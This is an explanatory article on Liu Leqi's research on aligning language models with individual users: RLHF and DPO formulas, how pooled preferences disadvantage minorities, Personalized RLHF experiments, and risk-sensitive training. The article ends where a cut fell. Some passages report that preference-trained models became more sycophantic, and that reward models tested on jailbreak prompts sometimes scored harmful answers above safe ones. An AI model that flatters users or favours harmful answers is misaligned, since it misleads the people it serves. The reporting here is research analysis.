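# Liu Leqi's research on aligning language models with individual people

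## Who is Liu Leqi, and why does she think one set of preferences cannot stand for everyone?

Liu Leqi is a machine-learning researcher at the University of Texas at Austin who studies how AI systems can learn from people who want different things. She completed her PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023 under Zachary Lipton, and spent one summer during the degree at Google DeepMind in London. She then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton. She has been an assistant professor at the University of Texas's McCombs School of Business since 2024, and has also worked one day a week at Google as a visiting researcher since 2025. Liu says her overall goal is to build "controllable machine intelligence that serves humanity safely".

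Liu's approach dates from her doctoral thesis, *Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2023), which proposes a three-step guideline for designing learning systems. The designer first identifies the people who matter to the task and which of their characteristics is relevant to it, then models that characteristic, and then builds the model into the learning algorithm. The thesis applies the guideline to recommender systems, whose users' tastes change, and to decision-support systems, whose users differ in their attitude to risk. Her best-known work on AI alignment, a method called Personalized RLHF, applies it to language models, where the people are the users and the characteristic is what each of them likes in an answer. Her objection to standard training starts with the fact that it pools many people's judgements and ignores who gave which.

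### How judgements become a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, and asks people which answer in each pair is better. From these comparisons the developer fits a reward model, a function that gives any answer a score for how much people like it. The fit needs some assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

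P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The probability depends only on the difference between them. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The developer then adjusts the language model so that it produces answers with high scores, while a penalty holds it near its starting point. The quantity to maximize is the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

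new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses that solution to skip the reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the new probability over the starting one, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences, the constant cancels, and what remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the language model directly:

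loss = −log σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

A is the answer the person chose, B is the one they rejected, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

### What pooling does to a minority

No term in these formulas stands for the person who made the judgement. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou et al., 2024), Liu, Xinyu Li, Ruiyang Zhou and Lipton say that leaving this term out assumes preference uniformity, meaning that every user has the same probability of preferring A to B. They point out that developers make the Bradley-Terry assumption knowingly but usually don't mention this one. Two lemmas in the paper show the problems it causes.

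Lemma 3.2 states that, for any pair of answers, the reward model's fitted probability that people prefer A equals the share of annotators in the training data who chose A. If 70 of 100 annotators choose A and 30 choose B, the fitted probability is 0.7, so the two answers' scores must differ by ln(7/3), about 0.85.

The fitted 70% still records the disagreement accurately. The minority loses out at the next step, when the developer optimizes the language model against the scores. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the formula above multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.85/β). At β = 0.1, that is (7/3) to the tenth power, so the trained model favours the majority's answer by about 4,800 to 1. At β = 0.5, the value Li and colleagues used in their own summarization experiment, the odds are a little over 5 to 1, and at β = 1 they are 7 to 3, matching people's choices.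 How strongly the model favours the majority therefore depends on β, which does not appear in the lemma. Even a model that answered in the proportion 7 to 3 would serve nobody well, because it would choose between the answers at random, regardless of who was asking.

Lemma 3.3 compares how badly the pooled figure describes each group. Take a majority of 70% whose members prefer A with probability 0.9, and a minority of 30% whose members prefer it with probability 0.2. The pooled probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. That is 0.21 away from the majority's true figure and 0.49 away from the minority's. In general each group's distance from the pooled figure is the size of the *other* group times the disagreement between them, so the minority always fares worse, and it fares worse still as the majority grows. With a majority of 90% the minority's distance rises to 0.63 and the majority's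 shrinks to 0.07. (The lemma as printed also has the minority worse off when the groups are equal in size, where the two distances are in fact the same. Nothing in the argument hangs on this.)

Both results are elementary, and Li and colleagues describe Lemma 3.2 as straightforward. Any average lies closer to the larger group. The argument has force because standard training takes such an average and then amplifies it. Others have since made the same complaint. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) object that a single reward model treats everyone's preferences as the same. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues attribute poor alignment with individuals to the single global objective that RLHF optimizes.

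### Is it really majority voting?

Li and colleagues state in Lemma 3.2 that the ordinary reward model "is equivalent to majority voting", but their proof in Appendix B supports this only when each prompt has two answers. They treat the reward gap between the two answers in each pair as a quantity that can vary independently, set the derivative of the loss with respect to that gap to zero, and read off the share of annotators who prefer each answer. With three answers, the gaps can't all vary independently, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

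For example, suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these shares, the score gaps between A and B, B and C, and C and A would each have to be ln 2. They would add up to 3 ln 2, but they must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts 50% for every pair instead of two thirds.

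*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which appeared a few weeks before the first version of Liu's paper, proves that a Bradley-Terry fit instead ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to one of the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that a solution exists.

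Borda count and majority rule can disagree. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C. Yet A wins on average 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although only the smaller group prefers it to A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known defects that RLHF inherits from Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head. The survey also credits Dai and Fleisig with a caution about the analogy with voting, since an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an enormous number of answers, and the set shifts as the model trains.

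The label "majority voting" is therefore right for a single pair of answers, once optimization has amplified the gap, but wrong in general. Liu's main point still holds, because Borda count also produces one pooled ranking for everybody, including people who would rank the answers differently.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a problem that neither lemma covers, because both count people and ignore how much the outcome matters to each one. They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The omission makes the answer slightly tidier for the majority but deprives the minority of information they need to pay for college. A rule that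 averaged benefits across people would keep the grant in, but comparisons record only which answer a person chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from such data, however much of it there is. Knowing who made each choice, as Liu proposes, would not reveal the size of the benefit either, but it would let the chatbot mention the grant to the students who want to hear about it.

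### Where one standard may be enough

Li and colleagues allow that assuming uniform preferences may be reasonable when the aim is to find preferences that users share, as with factuality and safety. They give style as an example of something users differ on.

Another theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues partly supports this. If people's departures from the average opinion are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the pooled fit ranks the answers exactly as average utility would. These assumptions seem to describe annotators who all want the true answer but sometimes misjudge which one it is, so that their disagreement is only noise.

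Safety is a harder case than the concession suggests. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of judgement. The annotators had been given different instructions and may not have differed in their values at all, but pooling their judgements still hid the difference in instructions.

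Their own remedy keeps the data pooled but learns a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide spread suggests disagreement, and a cautious developer can then judge answers by the low end of the spread. In one version, this cut the failure rate to 13.4%. Unlike Liu's approach, it needs no record of who judged what, which is an advantage, but it can only detect that people disagree and can't tell one user's view from another's.

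### A fault that remains when everyone agrees

Liu's other criticism of preference training, unrelated to differences between people, appears in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. The paper starts from the observation that the DPO loss depends only on a margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The loss improves whenever this margin grows. That can happen while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster, and the model then unlearns good answers. It can also happen while both become more likely, in which case the model learns bad ones.

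To see when this happens, consider a single training step. Each answer has a gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters so as to raise that answer's log-probability fastest. Write c for the gradient of the chosen answer and r for that of the rejected one. DPO moves the parameters along c − r, and to a first approximation the results are:

change for the chosen answer ≈ C × (|c|² − c·r)

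change for the rejected answer ≈ C × (c·r − |r|²)

C is a positive number, and c·r is the inner product of the two gradients, which is large when they are long and point the same way. The change in each answer's probability depends on the other answer's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely only if c·r is smaller than both squared lengths. If |c|² = 1, |r|² = 4 and c·r = 1.5, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −0.5C and the rejected one's by −2.5C. The margin widens by 2C, even though the chosen answer has become less likely. If the two lengths are exchanged, both answers become more likely. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer's gradient was longer, which explains why both probabilities so commonly fall.

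The gradients for two answers point the same way when the answers share most of their words. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the probability of the correct one rose. When both answers ended with the same words ("sentiment based on my judgement"), the probability of the correct answer fell, and longer shared endings made it fall further. The gradients for the words "positive" and "negative" opposed each other, while those for the shared words were closely aligned.

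Yuan and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts. Under plain DPO, the probabilities of chosen and rejected summaries fell together. Variants of DPO that explicitly reward a high probability for the chosen summary raised that probability. The exact threshold is less certain than the general pattern. In the tweet experiment with shared endings, the measured gradients met the condition for the correct answer's probability to rise, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the first-order approximation is too inaccurate in that case.

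The paper outlines two remedies. Normalized preference optimization divides each gradient by its own length before subtracting. The change for the chosen answer is then proportional to |c| × (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the gradients, which is never negative. In the numerical example above, the chosen answer would rise and the rejected one would fall. Sparse preference optimization would learn which words account for the contrast between the two answers and apply the loss only to those words. Yuan and colleagues present both as designs worth trying, and the main text reports no experiment with either.

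They argue that the fault matters most when one of the two answers is clearly good or bad in itself, such as an unsafe answer that should become rarer or a correct solution that a small model is copying from a stronger one. The fault is also relevant to Liu's personalization work. The version of Personalized RLHF that builds on DPO trains on the same kind of margin, so giving the model information about the user does not by itself remove the entanglement.

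### When people must share one outcome

Personalization resolves the objection to pooling preferences only when each user can receive a different answer. That is possible for summaries of an article, but people in the same country have to share a tax schedule. Liu worked on this kind of problem as an intern at DeepMind in 2022, and later co-authored *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a PNAS review of attempts to design auctions, taxes and other social rules with neural networks. When the people affected disagree, someone has to choose which policy to adopt, a problem the review calls "group alignment".

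One experiment in the review shows how much that choice matters. Four players receive coins in each round and decide how many to put into a common pool, which grows and is then divided among them under some rule. In the unequal version, one player receives 10 coins a round and the other three may receive as few as 2. If the rule returns equal shares, the rich player has little reason to contribute and the pool collapses. If it returns money in proportion to contributions, the rich player gets further ahead. Researchers trained a neural network to find the rule that would win the most votes from players. The resulting rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, and withholds returns from those who contribute a small fraction. In votes by new groups of players, it beat the alternatives the researchers had devised and the policies of human players who divided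 the pool themselves.

That experiment decided votes by simple majority, and three of the four players were poor. Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule risks disenfranchising people with legitimate minority views, and Liu and her co-authors make the same complaint about reward models. A user model cannot remove the problem here, because the group has to reach one decision. A designer can choose more carefully whom to consult, select representatives by lot, or adopt a more elaborate voting rule, but each of these still combines people's wishes into a single outcome. People may also vote strategically once they know the rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise the same worry about RLHF, where an annotator who understands Borda count can gain by misreporting a preference. Tacchetti and colleagues add that votes and numerical rewards leave out deliberation, institutions and political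 representation. They have some hope that language models could help people reach agreement by talking.

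## How does Personalized RLHF learn what one user wants, and how well does it work?

Personalized RLHF (P-RLHF) uses information about users that ordinary training discards. Each comparison in its training data comes with an identifier for the user who made it, such as an annotator number, and sometimes with text about that user, such as their age and occupation or a statement of what they want from a chatbot. Li and colleagues train a language model together with a small "user model", which turns the identifier and text into a user embedding, an array of numbers that represents the user's preferences.

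### The user model

A language model first converts every token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers. The explicit part of the user model converts the text about the user in the same way. The implicit part is a table with one entry per identifier. Each entry has the same format as a few converted tokens, usually ten, but its numbers need not correspond to any words. Training adjusts these numbers to fit the user's choices, so they can capture tastes the user never put into words. The table entry and the converted text then go in front of the converted prompt, and the model processes them all as one sequence. This technique is called soft prompting.

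Li and colleagues propose two main designs for the table. In the individual design, each user has a personal offset from an array that everyone shares:

embedding of user i = e₀ + oᵢ

The cluster design instead builds each embedding as a weighted mix of K shared arrays:

embedding of user i = wᵢ₁V₁ + wᵢ₂V₂ + … + wᵢₖVₖ

A user can put all the weight on one array, and so belong to a single cluster, or spread it across several. The cluster design needs far fewer numbers than separate offsets for each user. With 1,500 users, ten tokens per user and 4,096 numbers per token, separate offsets take about 61 million numbers, while ten shared arrays plus everyone's weights take about 425,000. Sharing also means that people with similar tastes contribute to the same arrays, which matters when each person has given little feedback.

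### The training objective

P-DPO, the version of the framework that builds on DPO, uses the DPO margin twice. Write m(u) for the margin when the model receives user u's embedding:

m(u) = β log(π(A | u)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B | u)/π₀(B))

loss = −α log σ(m(u)) − (1 − α) log σ(m(u₀))

The other symbols are the same as in the DPO loss, where A is the chosen answer and B is the rejected one. The user-specific term rewards the model for matching a person's comparison when given that person's identifier. The user-agnostic term uses the same comparison with a generic identifier, u₀, so that the generic embedding learns what users have in common. The number α, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms, and Li and colleagues mostly used 0.5. When they set it to 1, which drops the user-agnostic term, accuracy on known users rose slightly, but accuracy on new users fluctuated widely during training.

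A new user gets the generic embedding, plus their text if they have supplied any. Without text, the answers should resemble those of ordinary DPO. The method as published has no quick way to learn from a new user's first few judgements. The same two-term construction works with other training objectives, including the one used to train a separate reward model.

### Three annotators who got empty summaries

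Li and colleagues first tested P-DPO in a setting where they could work out the ideal behaviour in advance. They took the ten most prolific annotators in a public dataset of Reddit summaries and replaced their judgements with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer of two summaries and three always preferred the shorter. The language model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, had already been trained to summarize. It received the annotators' identifiers but no description of their preferences. On 50 test posts, the trained model wrote long summaries for the first group and empty summaries for the second.

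Li and colleagues count the empty answers as a success. If a user always picks the shorter summary, the probability of that choice is 1, which the Bradley-Terry model can produce only with an infinite gap in scores. The best answer for that user is then the shortest possible, which is an empty one. The training data contained no empty summaries, so the language model had extrapolated correctly from the user's preference for shorter ones.

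A real reader who picks the shorter of two summaries presumably still wants a summary, but these comparisons could not show that because none included a summary too short to be useful. Personalization can make this problem worse. In pooled data, disagreement between annotators keeps the score gap finite, so the penalty β can hold the model near its starting point. Separating the annotators removes that disagreement and makes the gap infinite, and then no finite β is enough to hold the model back. Real people are less consistent than these simulated annotators, so the effect should be milder in practice, but a personalized system still seems to need some standard of usefulness that does not come from the user's own comparisons.

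The experiment shows that an identifier is enough to separate conflicting tastes. On held-out pairs, ordinary DPO ranked the summaries correctly 75% of the time for the majority and 25% for the minority. P-DPO with the individual design reached 89% and 94%. Results were similar with 40 annotators, and a single token per user worked almost as well as ten. The cluster design matched the individual one with five shared arrays but did much worse with two, ranking about 51% of the minority's pairs correctly. Li and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's lack of flexibility. But two arrays should be enough for two preferences, so training may instead have failed to find the right clusters.

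### Six invented users

The next experiment used six profiles in three opposing pairs: answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, concise or exhaustive answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers. GPT-4 had labelled thousands of comparisons according to each profile. Li and colleagues treated each profile as a user and trained Tulu-7B, an open model, without giving it the profile descriptions. GPT-4 then used the profiles to judge the answers to 50 new instructions.

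| P-DPO compared with | Mean win rate | Lowest for any profile |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B before preference training | 88.9% | 59.6% |
| Tulu-7B after ordinary DPO | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Tulu-7B told the preference outright | 70.2% | 48.0% |

The profile that wanted exhaustive answers had all the lowest figures. Ordinary DPO could do little for any profile, because the profiles were designed to conflict with one another.

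Li and colleagues call the model in the last row an "oracle" and describe its performance as the level P-DPO aims for. It was a weak oracle because it was given the right instruction but wasn't trained on the comparisons. P-DPO was trained on more than 7,000 comparisons per profile, all labelled by the same model family that later judged the results. It could therefore learn which responses GPT-4 rates as "friendly", as well as that the user wants friendliness. A stricter test would have compared P-DPO with ordinary DPO given the written preference during training. Real users are also unlikely to supply thousands of comparisons.

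### What the PRISM result is worth

PRISM, a dataset collected in 2023, is much closer to real use. Its 1,500 participants from 75 countries described themselves and what they wanted from an AI, then talked with a selection of 21 language models and rated the answers. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 6,431 samples from PRISM, on average a handful per participant. Both P-DPO and ordinary DPO received the participants' self-descriptions, so any advantage for P-DPO should come from the learned embeddings.

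P-DPO beat ordinary DPO in 64.5% of comparisons with the individual design, 61.8% with ten clusters and 65.8% with 100. It also won 60.5% to 61.8% of comparisons with the answers participants had originally chosen, while ordinary DPO won 42.1%.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The three designs won on 49, 47 and 50 of 76 samples, so the paper's conclusion that clusters work best on PRISM rests on a difference of one sample. Sampling error alone gives the 65.8% win rate a range of about 55% to 76%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the samples come from only 20 people. Ten of those people were not in the training data. For them, P-DPO had only the generic embedding and their text, so their results cannot show that it learned an individual's taste from feedback.

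The scoring also counted a tie as a win for both models, so two evenly matched models would each score 50% plus half the share of ties. A score of 65.8% means that P-DPO lost on 34.2% of the samples. If 31.6% were ties, it also won on 34.2%, no more often than the other model. The paper does not report the number of ties.

Li and colleagues also tested a ten-cluster version that received no text about the user. It scored 51.3% against ordinary DPO on the original 20 users, which may be below break-even. On 70 randomly sampled users, it scored 65.4% over 256 conversation turns. The larger sample is more reassuring, but the 14-point difference for the same model shows that results from only 20 users are weak evidence.

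GPT-4o did all of this judging in place of the participants, playing each user based on their profile, their comments on the conversation and their ratings of other answers. Soon after the first version of the paper appeared, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, reported that model judges given a persona agreed poorly and inconsistently with the real people's preferences. Agreement improved when the judge could express uncertainty, and in the cases where it was confident, it did better than human third parties.

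### The participants return

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the test that the PRISM experiment lacked. They brought back 530 of the participants two years after their original ratings. Each participant talked with four models without knowing which was which. One was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as released. Another was the same model after ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings. A third was the P-DPO version, with an embedding learned from that participant's own ratings. The fourth had no extra training but received a written description of the participant in its prompt.

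After the opening answers, participants picked a favourite:

| Model | Share of first choices (25% expected by chance) |
|---|---|
| P-DPO | 31.8% |
| Ordinary DPO on pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Llama as released | 22.0% |
| Llama with a written user description | 17.7% |

Both trained models clearly beat the other two. The gap between the two trained models, which measures the value of personalization, was small. In trials where one of the two came first, P-DPO won about 53% of the time, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. After participants had held a full conversation with each model, they showed no significant difference in which of the two they ranked first, but they rated P-DPO 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. P-DPO led the untrained model by 5.8 points, so roughly three quarters of that lead came from training on feedback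 pooled across users.

This is far from the earlier win rates of 62% to 66%, although the baselines and scoring differ. Kirk and colleagues suggest that PRISM's participants may share more preferences than one would expect. They also point out that a pooled model can personalize indirectly, because people with different tastes tend to ask about different things and ordinary DPO can learn which style suits which kind of question. If participants returned with the same interests, their questions already gave the pooled model some information about their tastes.

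The study also gives P-RLHF some support. The trained models appealed to participants partly because their answers were longer, but P-DPO kept a significant lead over untrained Llama after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. P-DPO used ten embedding tokens per user and did better than the written descriptions, which took 175 to 581 tokens. Those descriptions were used in simple prompts for small open models, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with frontier models. Participants were also more comfortable with systems that learn from their explicit ratings than with systems that infer their tastes from demographics or chat history.

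Training also had drawbacks. On 10-point scales scored by another language model, the two trained models were 0.5 points more sycophantic than the others and 0.6 points more inclined to act as a friend. Participants favored both traits. A system that learns what each person likes will also learn that many people like flattery. A short test cannot show whether such a system benefits people over months of use.

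### How well can a model stand in for a person?

Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing every participant, which provides a check on the judging method behind Li and colleagues' PRISM result. The simulated users' overall scores for the four models correlated almost perfectly with the human scores. But when GPT-4o ranked transcripts of the real conversations, it put ordinary DPO ahead of P-DPO, reversing the human result on the comparison that matters for personalization.

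GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individuals' preferences. It named the participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it saw the real conversations and 32% when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. The simulated users also strongly favoured the model listed first in their input. When they held their own conversations, they ranked that model best in 45% of trials and the model listed last best in only 7%.

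Simulated users also preferred stock debates such as universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. The simulated users flattered the models far more than people did, and their conversations varied less from one user to the next. This lower variety is a serious flaw in a test of personalization, which depends on differences between people. Kirk and colleagues used a simple form of role-play, and simulators trained on human behaviour may do better.

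### An independent comparison

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study Liu had no part in, compared eight approaches on three datasets, including the reward-model version of P-RLHF. It measured how often each approach predicted which answer a user would prefer. P-RLHF was the most accurate on all three datasets, beating the approach of training a separate reward model for each user by up to 6%, probably because it can learn from similar users as well as from the user whose preferences it is predicting.

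Each method's gains depended on how much people disagreed. On the six GPT-4 profiles, where almost every comparison was controversial, differences between methods reached 36%. On the Reddit summaries with real judgements, nearly all the methods performed about the same. The five annotators agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, so there was little to personalize. Li and colleagues' first experiment used summaries from the same source, but with simulated judgements that made the annotators conflict.

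Dong and colleagues also looked at a user who agreed with the majority on only a third of comparisons, in a dataset that uses eight existing reward models as simulated people. A pooled reward model predicted this user's preferences poorly, a separate model predicted them well, and P-RLHF was only partly successful. This is a concern because the main justification for P-RLHF is that it protects minorities, though the result covers only one simulated user. Sharing information across users makes P-RLHF accurate on average, but it may also pull predictions for an unusual user towards everyone else's preferences.

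Personalization also damaged other abilities. When Dong and colleagues further trained a reward model on one user's preferences, its previously high scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. They measured this only for separate per-user models. P-RLHF's user-agnostic term might limit the damage, but they did not test that.

### Learning from a newcomer's first answers

P-RLHF's weakness with new users has a possible remedy in a closely related method. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few base functions:

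rᵢ(answer) = λᵢ₁φ₁(answer) + … + λᵢⱼφⱼ(answer)

The base functions φ come from earlier users' comparisons and then stay fixed. For a new user, the system estimates only the weights λ, using ordinary logistic regression. It picks each question to reduce its uncertainty about the weights as much as possible, and 10 to 20 answers are enough. With questions chosen at random, it needed more than 40 answers to do as well as it otherwise did with 15. The weights then steer the language model as it generates a response, with no retraining. P-RLHF's cluster design has a similar structure, so a developer could presumably freeze its shared arrays and fit only a new user's weights, but Li and colleagues did not try this.

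Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method on 28 volunteers. After each made 15 choices, they preferred the personalized answer to GPT-4o's default one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is direct human evidence, but the test compared the method with a generic model rather than one trained on pooled feedback, a baseline that did nearly as well as personalization in *PRISM-X*. Their PRISM experiment used synthetic labels because the method needs several people to judge the same pair of answers, and PRISM's participants each wrote their own prompts.

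*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, by Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), proves that a simple transformer, the type of network behind language models, can fail to recover a new person's preferences even from unlimited comparisons. The proof covers a one-layer network that decodes the choices linearly. Adding response times solves the problem, since a quick choice suggests a strong preference. Logistic regression can recover the preferences from comparisons alone under the same assumptions, so the failure is due to this way of decoding the choices rather than to comparisons in general.

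### Should a preference profile be readable?

Yuting Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* that user profiles stored as learned vectors are opaque and tied to the model that produced them. Users cannot read or correct these profiles, or take them to another service. P-RLHF's implicit embeddings have these drawbacks, and a developer who replaces the language model must learn the embeddings again.

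Their alternative is a model that writes a summary of the user's preferences and revises it as the user makes more choices. Training rewards summaries that help another model predict the user's choices and that are a good basis for later revisions. Their 8-billion-parameter system averaged 75.1% across nine benchmarks, 4.2 points above a larger open model. Its summaries also helped models other than the one used in training. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) similarly uses written personas. On PRISM and another dataset of human judgements, the personas significantly improved the predictions of model judges, but those of trained reward models only slightly. About 40% of the PRISM training entries came from users with too little data for a persona.

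Li and colleagues argue for embeddings on the grounds that people can't fully describe what they want. In *PRISM-X*, ten learned tokens beat a written profile, which fits this argument. A readable profile can also be wrong. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a language model extract facts about users from real and synthetic conversations. Annotators rejected or doubted 22% more of the facts from real conversations than from synthetic ones. The model would infer, for instance, that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. But errors in a readable profile can be caught. In a small trial, an automatic check followed by revision raised the share of facts that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%.

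Accurate facts about a user did not always improve the answers. Zhang and colleagues gave five language models only the facts that annotators considered relevant to the prompt. The annotators still judged 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than generic ones, while model judges rated the personalized answers more highly. Some of those judges favoured answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, but such mentions had little effect on the human annotators' ratings. The three annotators were not the users themselves, so they may have missed improvements that the users would have noticed.

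## Can a learning system reflect how people feel about risk?

Before she worked on language models, Liu studied how much people mind a small chance of a bad outcome, another trait that standard training ignores. Developers usually train a model to minimize its average loss, where the loss measures how wrong the model was on one case. The average doesn't show how the errors are spread. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.3 for everyone, while model B has a loss of 0.1 for 90% of people and 1.5 for the other 10%. B has the lower average (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.24), so standard training favors it, but many people would choose A to avoid the large loss.

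Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, describes choices like this. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more keenly than gains, and give rare extreme outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. The weights apply to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of losing at least a given amount. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) explains that using cumulative probabilities keeps the theory from violating stochastic dominance, which it would do if it predicted that people prefer an option with worse odds at every level of success.

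### Training on human risk

Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar (2019), in *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization*, took only the weighting of rare events from this theory and built it into training. They rank the cases by loss and give each a position p, from 0 for the smallest loss to 1 for the largest. Their weighting function is

w(p) = p + (3 − 3b)/(a² − a + 1) × (p³ − (a + 1)p² + ap)

Here a is the position at which w(p) equals p, and b sets how far the curve bends. A model's "human risk" is the average of its losses, each multiplied by the slope of w at that loss's position. When b is 1, the slope is 1 everywhere, so human risk is the ordinary average.

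They used a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 on real data, which roughly matches Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for large losses. With these values, the slope is 2.4 at both ends and 0.3 in the middle. The worst tenth of cases has a total weight of 0.20 instead of 0.10, so model B scores 0.80 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.38. Model A still scores 0.3, so it is now the better model.

The best tenth also gets a weight of 0.20, so with these settings the objective depends on how lopsided the losses are as well as how widely they vary. Liu and colleagues prove this for a family of models whose losses all have a mean and variance of 1. One model loses 0.67 on 90% of cases and 4 on the rest, which gives a human risk of 1.34. Another loses 1.33 on 90% of cases and gains 2 on the rest, which gives a human risk of 0.66. A model that loses 0 or 2 with equal probability has a human risk of exactly 1, the same as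 its average loss.

They also derive a similar curve from information theory, where rarer events carry more information. Weighting losses by this information gives a curve close to their own curve at b = 0.69, which is a much milder distortion than the b = 0.3 they took from human choices.

### Does human risk make models fairer?

Liu and colleagues expected that minimizing human risk would help minorities because it penalizes very large errors, which may fall on groups that a model fits badly. They first tested this on synthetic data in which one feature had an extra effect for 5% of cases. Minimizing human risk lowered the error for this minority and raised it for the majority. Minimizing conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss across a chosen share of cases with the largest losses, lowered the minority's error further when that share was small, but raised the majority's error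 more.

The results on real data were weaker. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the worst error rates were more similar across demographic groupings, but the model made more errors overall. On UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs, a neural network guessed each person's gender. It predicted "female" at different rates for white people and everyone else, and this gap narrowed from 8.8 to 8.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 87.7% to 87.5%. The gap had a standard deviation of about 2 points across ten runs, so the narrowing is no real evidence of an improvement.

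The reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, raised similar doubts. One called the effects small and noisy, and another asked why human attitudes to risk should set the standard for fairness. A third suggested that CVaR might be enough and warned that giving extra weight to very good outcomes could itself cause unfairness. The meta-reviewer called the paper "a borderline paper with some important and interesting contributions".

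A small example supports the warning about good outcomes. Suppose model C has a loss of 0.45 for everyone, while model D has a loss of 0 for 10% of people and 0.55 for the rest. C has the lower average loss and treats everyone alike. But D's human risk is 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44, compared with 0.45 for C, so minimizing human risk selects D, which leaves 90% of people worse off, whereas minimizing CVaR would select C.

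### One estimate for many attitudes to risk

If nobody is sure which weighting is right, a developer may want to compare models under several. A risk functional is any rule that turns a distribution of losses into one number, such as the mean, the variance, CVaR or human risk. In *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2022) show how to estimate many risk functionals at once.

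They start with the cumulative distribution function, a curve that gives the share of losses at or below each threshold. For N models and n test cases, they prove that, with probability 1 − δ, no model's measured curve is further from its true curve at any threshold than

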